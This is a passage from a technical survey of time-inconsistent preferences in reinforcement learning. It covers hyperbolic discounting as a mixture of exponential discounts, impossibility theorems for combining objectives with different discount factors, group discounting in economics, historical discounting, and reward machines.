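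Skalse and Abate find that mixing the actions of two sophisticated policies may produce a policy that is not sophisticated, whereas a reward maximiser that chooses at random among optimal actions is still optimal. When a later self is indifferent between two actions, the best choice for an earlier self may depend on which one the later self takes.

Learning algorithms therefore also need a new target. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) looks for equilibria in which the agent's successive selves may choose at random, to cover general discount functions. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning such equilibria in continuous time as very limited.

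### Hyperbolic discounting as a mixture of exponentials

Hyperbolic weights have a close connection with exponential ones. Fedus and colleagues show that every hyperbolic discount is a weighted average of exponential discounts. Give each γ between 0 and 1 the weight

w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1).

The average of γᵗ under these weights is

∫₀¹ w(γ)γᵗ dγ = (1/k) ∫₀¹ γ^(t + 1/k − 1) dγ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

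When k = 1, every γ has weight 1, so the mixture is uniform. A smaller k gives more weight to patient discounters (high γ), and a larger k gives more weight to impatient ones (low γ).

A policy's value is a weighted sum of its expected rewards, so the same averaging applies to values, provided they are finite. An exponential discounter values the full gym plan at −1 − 16γ + 30γ². Over the uniform mixture, γ averages ½ and γ² averages ⅓, so the average value is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which matches the hyperbolic value in the table. All the discounters in this mixture share one reward function, whereas an agent with several objectives and separate discount factors has a different reward function for each objective.

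The identity applies to one policy at a time. If each exponential discounter chooses its own best plan after buying, those with γ above 8/15 exercise and the rest go home. The average value of buying is then about 1.76, but no single plan achieves more than 1. So we can't generally find the best hyperbolic policy by solving the exponential problems separately and averaging their best values.

### Discounting as an uncertain risk

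The mixture can be interpreted in terms of risk. An exponential discount can represent a constant risk that the agent's task will end. If the task ends at a rate of λ per unit of time, the chance that it lasts until time t is e^(−λt), so the discount factor is γ = e^(−λ).

Now suppose the agent doesn't know λ. Fedus and colleagues build on a result published by Sozou in 1998. If λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, the overall chance of surviving until t is

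∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

Substituting γ = e^(−λ) turns this integral into the mixture above. Other beliefs about the risk give other discounts. For example, if λ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to k, the weight at t is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). Fedus and colleagues prove that every fixed policy has the same value with hyperbolic discounting in a safe environment as it has without discounting in an environment where λ is drawn from the exponential distribution once per episode.

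Pathworld is a small environment used to test the idea, in which the agent makes a single choice among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The mean risk was 0.05 per step. Hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best of five exponential discounts, γ = 0.975. The agent with that exponential discount still chose the right path, but it would make mistakes if it had fewer options. For example, if it could choose only between paths 2 and 9, it would choose path 2, because it values path 2 at 1.81 and path 9 at 1.16. By the hyperbolic formula, path 9 is worth more, at 1.78 compared with 1.67 for path 2.

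Pathworld cannot show what happens when an agent reconsiders, because the agent chooses only once. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) points out that surviving is evidence of a low risk. With k = 1, the expected risk falls from 1 at the start to 1/6 after five steps. The weight of a reward one step ahead should then be the chance that an agent that has survived until step 5 also survives until step 6, which is 6/7. The reward of 15 is therefore worth 12.9 at step 5, and the agent still prefers it to the reward of 10.

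An agent that updates its beliefs in this way is resolute, meaning that it does not abandon a plan. It may still choose differently at step 5 than at the start if each time it is offered 10 now or 15 at the next step. The hazard account can therefore explain why people discount distant delays less steeply, but it doesn't by itself explain why they give up on a plan as time passes. Returning to the original belief makes sense only if the risk is new, as it might be with a promise from a different stranger.

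Fedus and colleagues' learning agent uses one fixed policy and doesn't update its estimate of the risk. Schultheis and colleagues criticise it for this, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) repeats the criticism. That paper's method, which lets the policy depend on time, reached high returns faster than Fedus and colleagues' method.

### Dopamine neurons with different discount rates

If a hyperbolic discounter is a mixture of exponential ones, a brain might discount hyperbolically by combining many exponential estimates. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) modelled an agent as a collection of "micro-Agents", each with its own discount factor γ, and showed that the collection behaved like a hyperbolic discounter.

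Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for such diversity in the dopamine neurons of mice. Many neuroscientists think these neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward. The mice learned that each of four odours predicted water after a different delay, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Masset and colleagues then measured how strongly each of 50 neurons responded to each odour.

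Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. Exponential curves fitted the responses of individual neurons better than hyperbolic curves did. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. An earlier study had found hyperbolic discounting in single neurons, but Masset and colleagues think its use of unexpected rewards to represent zero delay probably biased the result.

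Masset and colleagues also recorded 43 of the neurons while the mice moved along a virtual track towards a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the discount rate depends partly on the neuron and not only on the task. A set of values at different discount rates contains information about when a reward will arrive, and the researchers could estimate the delays from the neurons' combined responses.

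These results support the idea that neurons have different discount factors, but how the brain might combine their signals into a decision remains an open question. The neurons' discount factors did not correlate with how the mice licked in anticipation of the water, the study's measure of discounting in behaviour. The mice also never had to choose between a small early reward and a large late one.

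### What behaviour reveals about such an agent

Inverse reinforcement learning has to separate what an agent wants from how it discounts the future. Skalse and Abate examine how far this is possible when the observer has unlimited data and knows both the discount function and whether the agent is resolute, naive or sophisticated. Their agents choose somewhat at random but favour actions with higher values, so their behaviour reveals more than which action they prefer.

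Even so, different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, an observer of the naive agent could not distinguish the original reward for the gym from the alternative below. Going home has a reward of 0 in both.

| | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 2 |
| After-effects of exercise | 30 | −6 |

At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 under the original reward and 2 − 3 = −1 under the alternative. At the start, buying a membership and then following the best plan from there is worth 1 under both. The agent therefore buys and exercises with the same probabilities under either reward. But an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 should exercise under the original reward, and should buy a membership and never exercise under the alternative, so the observer cannot tell whether skipping the gym is a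 lapse or what the person wants.

A sophisticated agent's behaviour would reveal the difference in the reward for buying. But if we change that reward back to −1 in the alternative, a sophisticated agent also behaves the same way under both reward functions, while the patient optimum still differs.

Skalse and Abate describe the ambiguity exactly for naive and sophisticated agents. Two rewards produce the same behaviour when the values they give to the actions in each state differ only by a constant for that state. This generalises potential shaping, but there is no simple formula for the change in reward. A change that preserves behaviour in one environment may also fail to preserve it in another. They leave the question open for resolute agents.

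For all three kinds of agent, they prove that behaviour does not determine the optimal policy of an exponential discounter. In almost any environment whose episodes must end, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. This holds for every discount factor γ except the agent's own weight for a delay of one step, which is ½ in the gym example. Even with that γ, behaviour does not determine the optimal policy in some environments if the two discount functions differ at longer delays. Someone who wants to help a hyperbolic discounter act more patiently therefore needs information beyond her behaviour.

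If the reward is known, one can instead try to infer the discount function. Schultheis and colleagues do this from the moments when a person switches from one action to another. The two actions should be equally good at such a moment, so its timing gives an equation for the discount function's parameters.

### When an exponential stand-in works better

An assistant may not need an accurate model of the person it helps. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin et al., 2025) considers an app that encourages someone to reach a goal, such as doing her physiotherapy, when a smaller reward is closer. At each step the app can send a reminder that temporarily makes her more patient. An unnecessary reminder annoys her, but without a necessary one she may not reach the goal.

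Moore and colleagues replace the user's hyperbolic discount, 1/(1 + kt), with an exponential one whose γ is 1/(1 + k), the fraction of a reward's weight left after the first step of delay. The hyperbolic curve is steepest at that step, and the exponential curve is equally steep at every step, so whenever she prefers the nearer of two rewards, the exponential discount also favours it. They prove that the app then never misses a necessary reminder, assuming that her actions have certain outcomes, that she incurs no penalties on the way, and that the app treats its reminders as fully effective. A more common choice, γ = e^(−k), also never misses a necessary reminder but leads to more unnecessary ones.

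Moore and colleagues then dropped most of these assumptions and simulated people in 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states. The app had to learn how actions led from one state to another. It earned more reward with the exponential stand-in than with a hyperbolic model that used the person's true k. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately, but its remaining errors made the app miss more necessary reminders. When they gave the app the true transitions, the hyperbolic model did as well as an app with perfect knowledge. The stand-in's advantage therefore came from its tolerance of errors about the environment, in a task where excessive caution lost little reward.

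The simulated people also never changed their minds as a reward came closer, so the experiment left out the most distinctive feature of hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1, the stand-in has γ = ½ and always predicts that the person will choose a reward of 10 over a reward of 15 that arrives one step later. When the 10 is five steps away and the 15 is six, she prefers the 15, so a reminder sent because of this prediction would count as unnecessary. But if she is naive, she will take the 10 when she reaches it, as the stand-in predicted.

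## Agents that combine objectives with different time horizons

Some agents combine objectives that differ both in how far they look ahead and in what they reward, whereas the exponential discounters in a hyperbolic mixture differ only in how far they look ahead. For example, a household robot might serve a couple in which one partner is saving for retirement and the other would rather spend the money now. One person can also have both desires at once. Pitis asks whether a single reward can represent such a combination when each objective is an ordinary Markov reward with its own discount.

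### The procrastinator

Each day a person either works or plays, and there is only one state. The play objective gives a reward of 0.5 for each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5, because she enjoys play mostly on the day itself. The work objective gives a reward of 0.3 for each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9, because the benefits of work arrive late. She values a plan by adding its values under the two objectives.

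| Plan | Play value | Work value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow she faces the same choice and again decides to play for just one day. If she makes a new plan every morning, she plays for ever, which was worth only 1.00 at the start. Pitis calls this the worst possible outcome. It is the worst of the four plans, but working once and then playing for ever would be worth even less, at 0.8.

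She is naive in the sense of the previous section, but a sophisticated agent would also play every day, unless its later choices depended on what it did today. Playing today adds 0.5 and working today adds 0.3, whatever the agent does on later days.

No Markov reward makes her best plan the only optimum. With a single state, a reward that makes playing optimal today makes it optimal every day. If working is also optimal, the two actions tie and every plan is equally good. Choosing at random doesn't help, since playing with probability q each day is worth 3 − 2q, which is never more than 3.00. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that when an agent maximises a sum of rewards with different discount factors, all policies that ignore the date, including randomised ones, may fall short of the optimum by some fixed amount.

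### Why combining objectives means adding them

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that the procrastinator has little choice but to add the two values, though one might blame her trouble on doing so. Mongin (1994) counts Harsanyi's theorem among the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one.

The theorem assumes that each individual preference satisfies the vNM axioms, and so does the combined one. It adds a condition called Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two options, the combined preference is indifferent too. It follows that the combined value of any option is a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant:

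V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

To see why, we can describe each option by the list of values the objectives give it. Two options with the same list are equally good by every objective, so the combined value can depend only on the list. The list for a lottery between two options is the probability-weighted average of their lists, and by the vNM theorem its combined value must be the same weighted average of their combined values. Only a weighted sum of the listed values, plus a constant, has this property. For example, if the procrastinator multiplied her two values instead of adding them, playing for ever and working for ever would each score 0. An even chance of one or the other has values of ½ and 1½, so it would score ¾, and she would strictly prefer tossing a coin to either of its results.

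The weights can be negative. Pitis chose Pareto indifference over stronger conditions to allow this, so that the combination can count a sociopath's preferences in reverse. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that Harsanyi also used the indifference version. The most important point for an agent acting over time is that the same weights apply to every option, whatever state the option starts from.

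The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If a robot's two owners disagree about the chance of rain, they may associate the same plan with different lotteries, and then the theorem does not apply. Pitis suggests evaluating both owners' goals with the robot's own probabilities, but the result may differ from what either owner would have asked for.

### The step that forces equal discounts

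Pitis then adds dynamic consistency, which the procrastinator violates when she drops her plan each morning. Suppose every objective satisfies this condition and the vNM axioms, and the method of combination has to work for any set of objectives and give each of them some influence. By the impossibility theorem, no Markov aggregate can then satisfy dynamic consistency, the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference together.

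The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. Take two plans that begin with the same action and continue with A or B from tomorrow. Let D₁ be how much more the first objective values A than B tomorrow, and let D₂ be the same for the second objective. Seen from today, these gaps shrink to γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂, because the rewards for the shared action cancel. By Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate gap today is

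w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

But the aggregate is itself dynamically consistent, so it has a discount γ of its own. Its gap today must also be γ times its gap tomorrow:

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

These expressions must be equal for every A and B. If A and B are equally good under the first objective but not the second, D₁ is 0 and γ must equal γ₂. If they are equally good only under the second, γ must equal γ₁. So all three discounts must be equal.

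For the procrastinator, playing once and then working for ever has the same play value, 0.5, as working once and then playing for ever. The plans differ only in work value, which is 2.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Starting both plans a day later shrinks this gap from 2.4 to 2.16, so the aggregate discount would have to be 0.9.

Another comparison is between working once and then playing for ever, and a lottery with a 10% chance of working for ever and a 90% chance of playing for ever. Both options have a work value of 0.3. Their play values are 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, and adding another day at the start of both halves the gap from 0.4 to 0.2. By this comparison, the aggregate discount would have to be 0.5.

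If the objectives have equal discounts, the contradiction disappears and a designer can add the rewards. Pitis notes that earlier work in reinforcement learning assumed equal discounts when merging tasks but did not justify the assumption. The impossibility would also disappear if there were a correct time preference that every objective should have. Pitis raises this possibility but does not pursue it.

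### Updating the weights

The proof uses the same weights today and tomorrow. If the weights may change, the two expressions for the gap agree whenever tomorrow's weight for each objective, w′, satisfies

γw′₁ = w₁γ₁ and γw′₂ = w₂γ₂.

After every step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount. It may also divide all the weights by a common factor γ, which doesn't affect its choices.

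The procrastinator starts with weights of 1 and 1. After a day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so she goes to work as planned. With the original weights, the same two plans would be worth 3.00 and 3.20, and she would put off work again.

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
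|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.0625 | 0.2187 |

The rewards in the last two columns are no longer Markov, since the same action earns less on later days. They become Markov if the state also includes the accumulated weight of each objective, which is one number per objective. The agent can update these numbers at each step, so it does not need to store its full history.

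With constant discounts, the agent doesn't even need these numbers, because it can work out every weight from the date. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz reduce sums of differently discounted rewards to ordinary discounted problems by adding the time to the state. They trace research on mixtures of this general kind back to 1982, and one of the first two papers was about maintaining a state's roads. The date is not enough if the discounts depend on what the agent does. For example, if each day of play carries a risk of losing the job, which would end all later rewards for work, then the weight on work depends on how many days the person has played as well as on the date.

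The accumulated weights leave every policy's starting value unchanged, as the clock does for a single non-exponential discounter, so this reduction also preserves the ordering of all policies in every environment.

### Why the most patient objective wins

Each day, the ratio of the weight on play to the weight on work is multiplied by 5/9, so after ten days it is about 0.3%. In general, the objective with the highest discount factor eventually outweighs all the others, however small its initial weight.

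*Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) gives a formula for when this happens if there are finitely many states and actions. Let ε be the smallest loss that a single wrong action can cause to the most patient objective. For each other objective, take the difference between its best and worst values, and multiply it by (its discount factor ÷ the highest discount factor)ⁿ, where n is the time step. Once these products add up to less than ε, an optimal policy takes only actions that are optimal for the most patient objective. If several such actions remain, the policy chooses among them by the next most patient objective, and so on.

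For the procrastinator, a wrong action lowers the value of the work objective by 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, and play values range from 0 to 1, so the formula requires (5/9)ⁿ < 0.3, which first holds on day 3. This estimate is conservative, since she actually starts working for good on day 1.

This result does not cover hyperbolic discounting. The mixture that produces it contains discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, so it has no largest discount factor that could come to dominate.

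The same thing happens in economic models of groups. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) considers people with different discount factors who pool their capital and divide the output efficiently. Their weights in the group's decisions follow the same update rule. In the long run, the most patient person's share of consumption approaches 100%, while the others' shares fall towards zero or bare subsistence, an outcome known as Ramsey's conjecture. This is harmless when the impatient objective is someone's wish to play, but an impatient person might not agree in advance to an arrangement that shrinks their share in this way.

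### Groups of exponential discounters

Economists found the same conflict when a group makes decisions about a stream of consumption that its members share. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple named Constantine and Patience, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, who maximise the sum of their utilities. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. If both options come a day later, they compare 13 with 13.35 and prefer to wait for the 15.

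The couple's weight for tomorrow is 65% of its weight for today, but its weight for the day after is 68% of its weight for tomorrow. An option worth 10 beats one worth 15 a day later only if this percentage is below 66.7%. The percentage keeps rising towards 80%, Patience's discount factor, so the couple looks more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of exponential discounters with the same utility function is biased towards the present in this way if at least two members with positive weights have different discount factors. An economist who studies such a household as if it were one person could therefore conclude that it discounts inconsistently, even though neither member does.

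The group cannot avoid this by adopting an average discount factor. The table shows why, using an example from Jackson and Yariv with specific numbers filled in. Each column is a stream of utility over three days.

| Discount factor | 10, 10, 10 | 11, 4, 16 | 12, 4, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| ½ | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

Suppose a group has two members, with discount factors of 0 and 1. Both prefer the stream 11, 4, 16 to the stream 10, 10, 10. A planner who used the average discount factor, ½, would choose 10, 10, 10 and overrule them both. Jackson and Yariv prove more generally that if a collective utility function matches every unanimous preference and is time-consistent in their sense, its discount factor must belong to one of the members. If members with the same discount factor also have equivalent utilities, the function reproduces one member's preferences,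 which makes that member a dictator.

Voting does not solve the problem. If a third member has a discount factor of ½, one majority prefers 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10, a different majority prefers 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16, and a third prefers 10, 10, 10 to 12, 4, 13. The group's preferences are therefore cyclic, so the member with the median discount factor does not decide the outcome.

The two impossibility theorems rest on different assumptions. Jackson and Yariv need no lotteries over plans, but they assume smooth utilities and a condition about unanimous strict preferences. Pitis uses lotteries and Pareto indifference, and allows discounts to depend on the state and action. In both settings, a dictatorial aggregate, which gives all its weight to one objective, avoids the contradiction. Pitis's theorem excludes it only because it requires every objective to have some influence.

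### What a consistent group has to give up

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the conclusion about groups depends on running together three properties:

- Stationarity: today's ranking of two options stays the same if both move a day later.
- Time invariance: the group ranks options by the same rule every day, counting delays from that day.
- Time consistency: the group's ranking today of tomorrow's options is the ranking it will have tomorrow.

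Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A non-dictatorial group whose members have different discount factors cannot be stationary, so it must give up either time invariance or time consistency. Jackson and Yariv define consistency in terms of stationarity and take time invariance for granted. Millner and Heal instead keep time consistency, and prove that a group maximising a weighted sum is consistent exactly when each member's weight at date t is proportional to their initial weight times their discount factor to the power t. Pitis derived the same rule seven years later from different axioms. His assumption that preferences ignore history plays the same role as time invariance.

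For Constantine and Patience, the weights after one day are 0.5 and 0.8. Taking the 10 is then worth 13 and waiting for the 15 is worth 13.35, as they judged the day before, so they wait.

The distinction also affects how to read the experimental evidence. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked people to act as planners for groups whose members had different discount factors. About three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent by the experiment's definition. To control the discount factors, the experimenters used tokens of different colours in place of payments on different dates. For example, a member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one.

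Millner and Heal object that the planners made each choice only once and never had to reconsider a plan after part of it had happened. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against stationarity, but it cannot show that the planners would have abandoned their plans. They also cite a study of household spending in which Adams and colleagues rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for a model whose weights change by Millner and Heal's rule.

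### Hyperbolic discounting as resetting the weights

The hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 is a uniform mixture of exponential discounters, so we can treat each discount factor as a separate objective. The agent in the earlier example gives up its plan to wait for 15 instead of taking 10 because it resets the objectives to equal weights at every step.

Suppose that it updates the weights instead. After five steps, the weight on each γ is proportional to γ⁵. A reward one step away then counts for

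∫₀¹ γ⁶ dγ / ∫₀¹ γ⁵ dγ = (1/7)/(1/6) = 6/7

as much as an immediate one, and the agent waits as planned.

After surviving five steps, an agent unsure of the risk in its environment also arrived at 6/7. The fractions match because, if γ is the unknown chance of surviving each step, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each γ by γ after every step survived and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An agent that resets its weights is in effect forgetting that it has survived.

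Simpler mixtures give other familiar patterns. Suppose a group has two members, one who cares only about today and one who has an ordinary discount factor δ, and the second has a share β of the total weight. The group's weights on successive periods are then 1, βδ, βδ² and so on, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. In a variant by Jackson and Yariv, the impatient members want some consumption today but do not care how much, so the group behaves as if postponing all consumption carried a fixed cost.

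### Whose preferences the agent keeps

The update rule keeps choices consistent by making every later choice serve the first day's preferences. The procrastinator who works on day 1 no longer gives play the weight she would if she decided afresh. Pitis remarks that this is almost what dynamic consistency means. If the days are successive generations, the first generation's preferences dictate what every later generation chooses.

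In *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, Ferejohn and Page added a form of stationarity to Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining individual rankings, and found that any rule for choosing over time that satisfies these axioms must make the first generation a dictator. *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* later proved that no rule satisfies them all. A modified version of stationarity allows only a strict hierarchy, in which the first generation decides, the second decides when the first is indifferent, and so on.

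Whether the plan made on the first day should govern later choices depends on the case. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who resets the weights would divide what is left equally, and so take money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would find this unfair. It seems fairer to judge each twin's share by everything she has enjoyed since the inheritance. Millner and Heal show that fixed weights on utility counted from that date lead to the same choices as the update rule.

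They contrast this with a country that discovers oil and whose citizens decide in each generation how much to extract. Only people alive at the time can vote, and each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions afresh, so resetting is the more realistic description. Millner and Heal do not claim that it is the better way to decide. An agent whose values change over the years lies between these cases, since its later selves are the same agent but may no longer share the goals for which it made the plan.

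Giving each generation a positive weight does not remove the problem. Pitis notes that the weights of infinitely many generations must have a finite total, so beyond some date all the remaining generations together count for very little. If utilities are bounded, a finite number of early generations effectively determines the choice. Ignoring time also fails, for a different reason. A rule that chose the fixed policy with the best average value across all the procrastinator's daily selves would have her work for ever, giving each self a value of 3.00, even though playing on the first day would raise the first self's value to 3.20 without lowering the later selves' values.

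### Historical discounting

Chichilnisky (1995), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, proposed axioms that prevent the ranking of options from depending only on the present or only on the future. Pitis looks for a similar compromise, starting from the fact that the first self cares very little about the distant future. If the procrastinator plays once and then works for 30 days, the first self gets more than 3.00, whatever happens afterwards.

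One option is to follow the update rule for N steps and then reset the weights. The procrastinator would then play once every N days. Pitis prefers to let old preferences fade gradually, which he calls historical discounting. After each step, the new weight of an objective is

η × (old weight × own discount ÷ aggregate discount) + (1 − η) × fresh weight,

where η is between 0 and 1 and the fresh weight is the one the agent would choose if it started now. At η = 1 this is the ordinary update rule, and at η = 0 the agent resets its weights at every step.

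Pitis tests the idea on a procrastinator whose values change. Over the first ten days, her weight shifts steadily from the original play objective to a new one, which has a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards a day of play only if she hasn't played in the previous nine days. The last column gives the value of her behaviour to her first self.

| η | Resulting behaviour | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
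| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | Play for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 days, then play every tenth day | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

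At η = 0.95 the first self loses only about 1% of the best possible value, and the new preferences still take effect in the end. However, the table does not show the effect on the later selves, who are worse off under a higher η because it delays her return to playing. Her values have changed completely by day 10, but she doesn't play again until day 24 at η = 0.95, or day 51 at η = 0.98.

The update rule for historical discounting fixes only the ratios between the weights, so the theory leaves the aggregate discount undetermined. One could set it to the highest individual discount, which is 0.9 for the original procrastinator, or rescale the weights to add up to 1 at each step, as Alcalá does. With rescaling, the aggregate discount is the weighted average of the individual discounts, which for the procrastinator rises from 0.7 towards 0.9 as the weight shifts from play to work. Under the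 ordinary update rule, the choice doesn't affect behaviour, because it multiplies the values of all plans from a given history by the same positive number.

Under historical discounting, the aggregate discount does affect behaviour, because the agent adds fresh weights to old ones, so their relative size matters. The original procrastinator, whose values do not change, illustrates this with η = 0.9. If the aggregate discount is 0.9, the weight on play settles at a fifth of the weight on work, so the fresh weights always retain some influence. If the aggregate discount is 0.5, the weight on work is multiplied by 1.62 every day before the fresh weight of 0.1 is added. The fresh weights soon become negligible, and the first day's preferences never fade. Pitis calls the choice of aggregate discount a normative question and leaves it unanswered, apart from an assumption for the numerical example.

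## Adding memory to the state to recover a Markov reward

State augmentation adds a record of the past to the state, such as the previous choice made by the agent that likes variety. How much the record must contain depends on which past events affect what the agent wants next.

### Which histories can share a memory

Put two histories h and h′ in the same group if they lead to the same preferences over everything that can follow. That is, for all lotteries L and M over continuations,

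h·L ≽ h·M if and only if h′·L ≽ h′·M.

If the same transition t follows both histories, the longer histories h·t and h′·t are also in the same group, because every continuation of h·t is a continuation of h that starts with t. An agent that records only its current group can therefore work out the next group from the current one and the latest transition.

For an agent that satisfies the vNM axioms, the groups also determine a reward. The argument is the one that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh used for single transitions. Choose one history from group g, and let u_g(x) be the utility that a continuation x adds to it. For any other history in the group, the added utilities rank all lotteries over continuations in the same order, so they equal u_g times a positive constant. If transition t leads from group g to group g′, then

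u_g(t·x) = r(g, t) + m(g, t)u_g′(x),

where r(g, t) is the immediate change in utility and m(g, t) is a positive multiplier. Both depend only on the current group and the latest transition, so if there are finitely many groups, a finite memory is enough.

The converse also holds. Suppose a reward with a finite memory and positive multipliers represents the agent's preferences. For histories with the same memory value, the past can affect the utility of a continuation only by adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Neither changes how continuations rank, so these histories are in the same group, and there are at most as many groups as memory values. A multiplier of 0, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* treats as a separate case, adds at most one group, in which the agent is indifferent between all continuations. So a vNM agent has a finite-memory reward with transition-dependent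 discounts exactly when its histories fall into finitely many groups.

This result needs discounts above 1. Suppose a quiz contestant earns 1 for each correct answer and can press a button as often as she likes to double all later prizes. Pressing it never changes how she ranks what might follow, so there is only one group, and the button has a multiplier of 2. A correct answer adds 1,024 after ten presses and 2,048 after eleven, and more presses can raise this amount without limit. With a finite memory and no discounts above 1, there would be a fixed limit on what one answer could add.

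Haskell uses a stricter test, which merges histories only if every continuation is equally good after both. This would create a separate group for each number of button presses, but the construction also covers agents that do not maximise expected utility, provided their tasks have a fixed length. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) applies a similar test when the designer has already written down a history-dependent reward. It groups histories that end in the same state and earn the same rewards under every continuation, and proves that any equivalent MDP needs at least one state per group.

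A resolute hyperbolic discounter's clock and the procrastinator's changing weights are also memories, but they can take infinitely many values. The ratio between the procrastinator's weights changes every day, so no two days share a group and no finite memory reproduces all her preferences. To follow her best plan, though, she only needs to remember whether the first day has passed.

### A reward machine for fetching coffee

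A reward machine, which Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a finite memory with rewards attached. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states, and an ordinary reward function for each machine state.

Suppose an office, a corridor and a kitchen lie in a row. A robot starts in the office and has to bring back coffee from the kitchen. The machine needs three states.

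| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Robot enters the kitchen | Carrying | 0 |
| Empty | Anything else | Empty | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot enters the office | Delivered | 1 |
| Carrying | Anything else | Carrying | 0 |
| Delivered | Anything | Delivered | 0 |

The robot first goes to the corridor, and the machine stays in Empty. When the robot enters the kitchen, the machine moves to Carrying. The robot goes back to the corridor, still without a reward, and earns 1 on its fourth step, when it enters the office. With γ = ½, the return is γ³ = ⅛.

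If the robot instead received a reward of 1 every time it entered the office, whatever had happened before, its best policy would be to step into the corridor and straight back forever, for a return of ½ + ⅛ + … = ⅔.

The reward in the table becomes Markov if the state consists of both the robot's location and the machine state. Seven of the nine combinations can occur. In the corridor, the robot should go to the kitchen if the machine is in Empty and to the office if it is in Carrying. These are different preferences over the same continuations, so the two machine states belong to different groups.

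Alur and colleagues also define an abstract version whose rules refer to labels such as "kitchen" instead of particular states, so the same machine works in any building whose rooms have the right labels. A designer may not have to write the machine by hand, since *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents an algorithm that learns reward machines from preferences.

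### One remembered choice

For the agent that likes variety, the memory holds its last choice, or nothing at the start. The reward is 1 if the agent switches and 0 otherwise. The reward for b after a now represents the preference for ab over aa, and the reward for a after b represents the preference for ba over bb. These rewards are separate numbers, so the preferences no longer conflict.

The same memory solves the bell task, in which a conveyor moves the robot between two places and Alice wants it to ring in exactly one of them. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it does the opposite of what it did on the previous step. With γ = ½, both acceptable policies have a return of ½ + ¼ + … = 1, while ringing in both places and never ringing have a return of 0. Tossing a coin at every step has an expected return of only ½. Miura's multidimensional rewards could not exclude this random policy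 while keeping both acceptable ones.

### Goals in linear temporal logic

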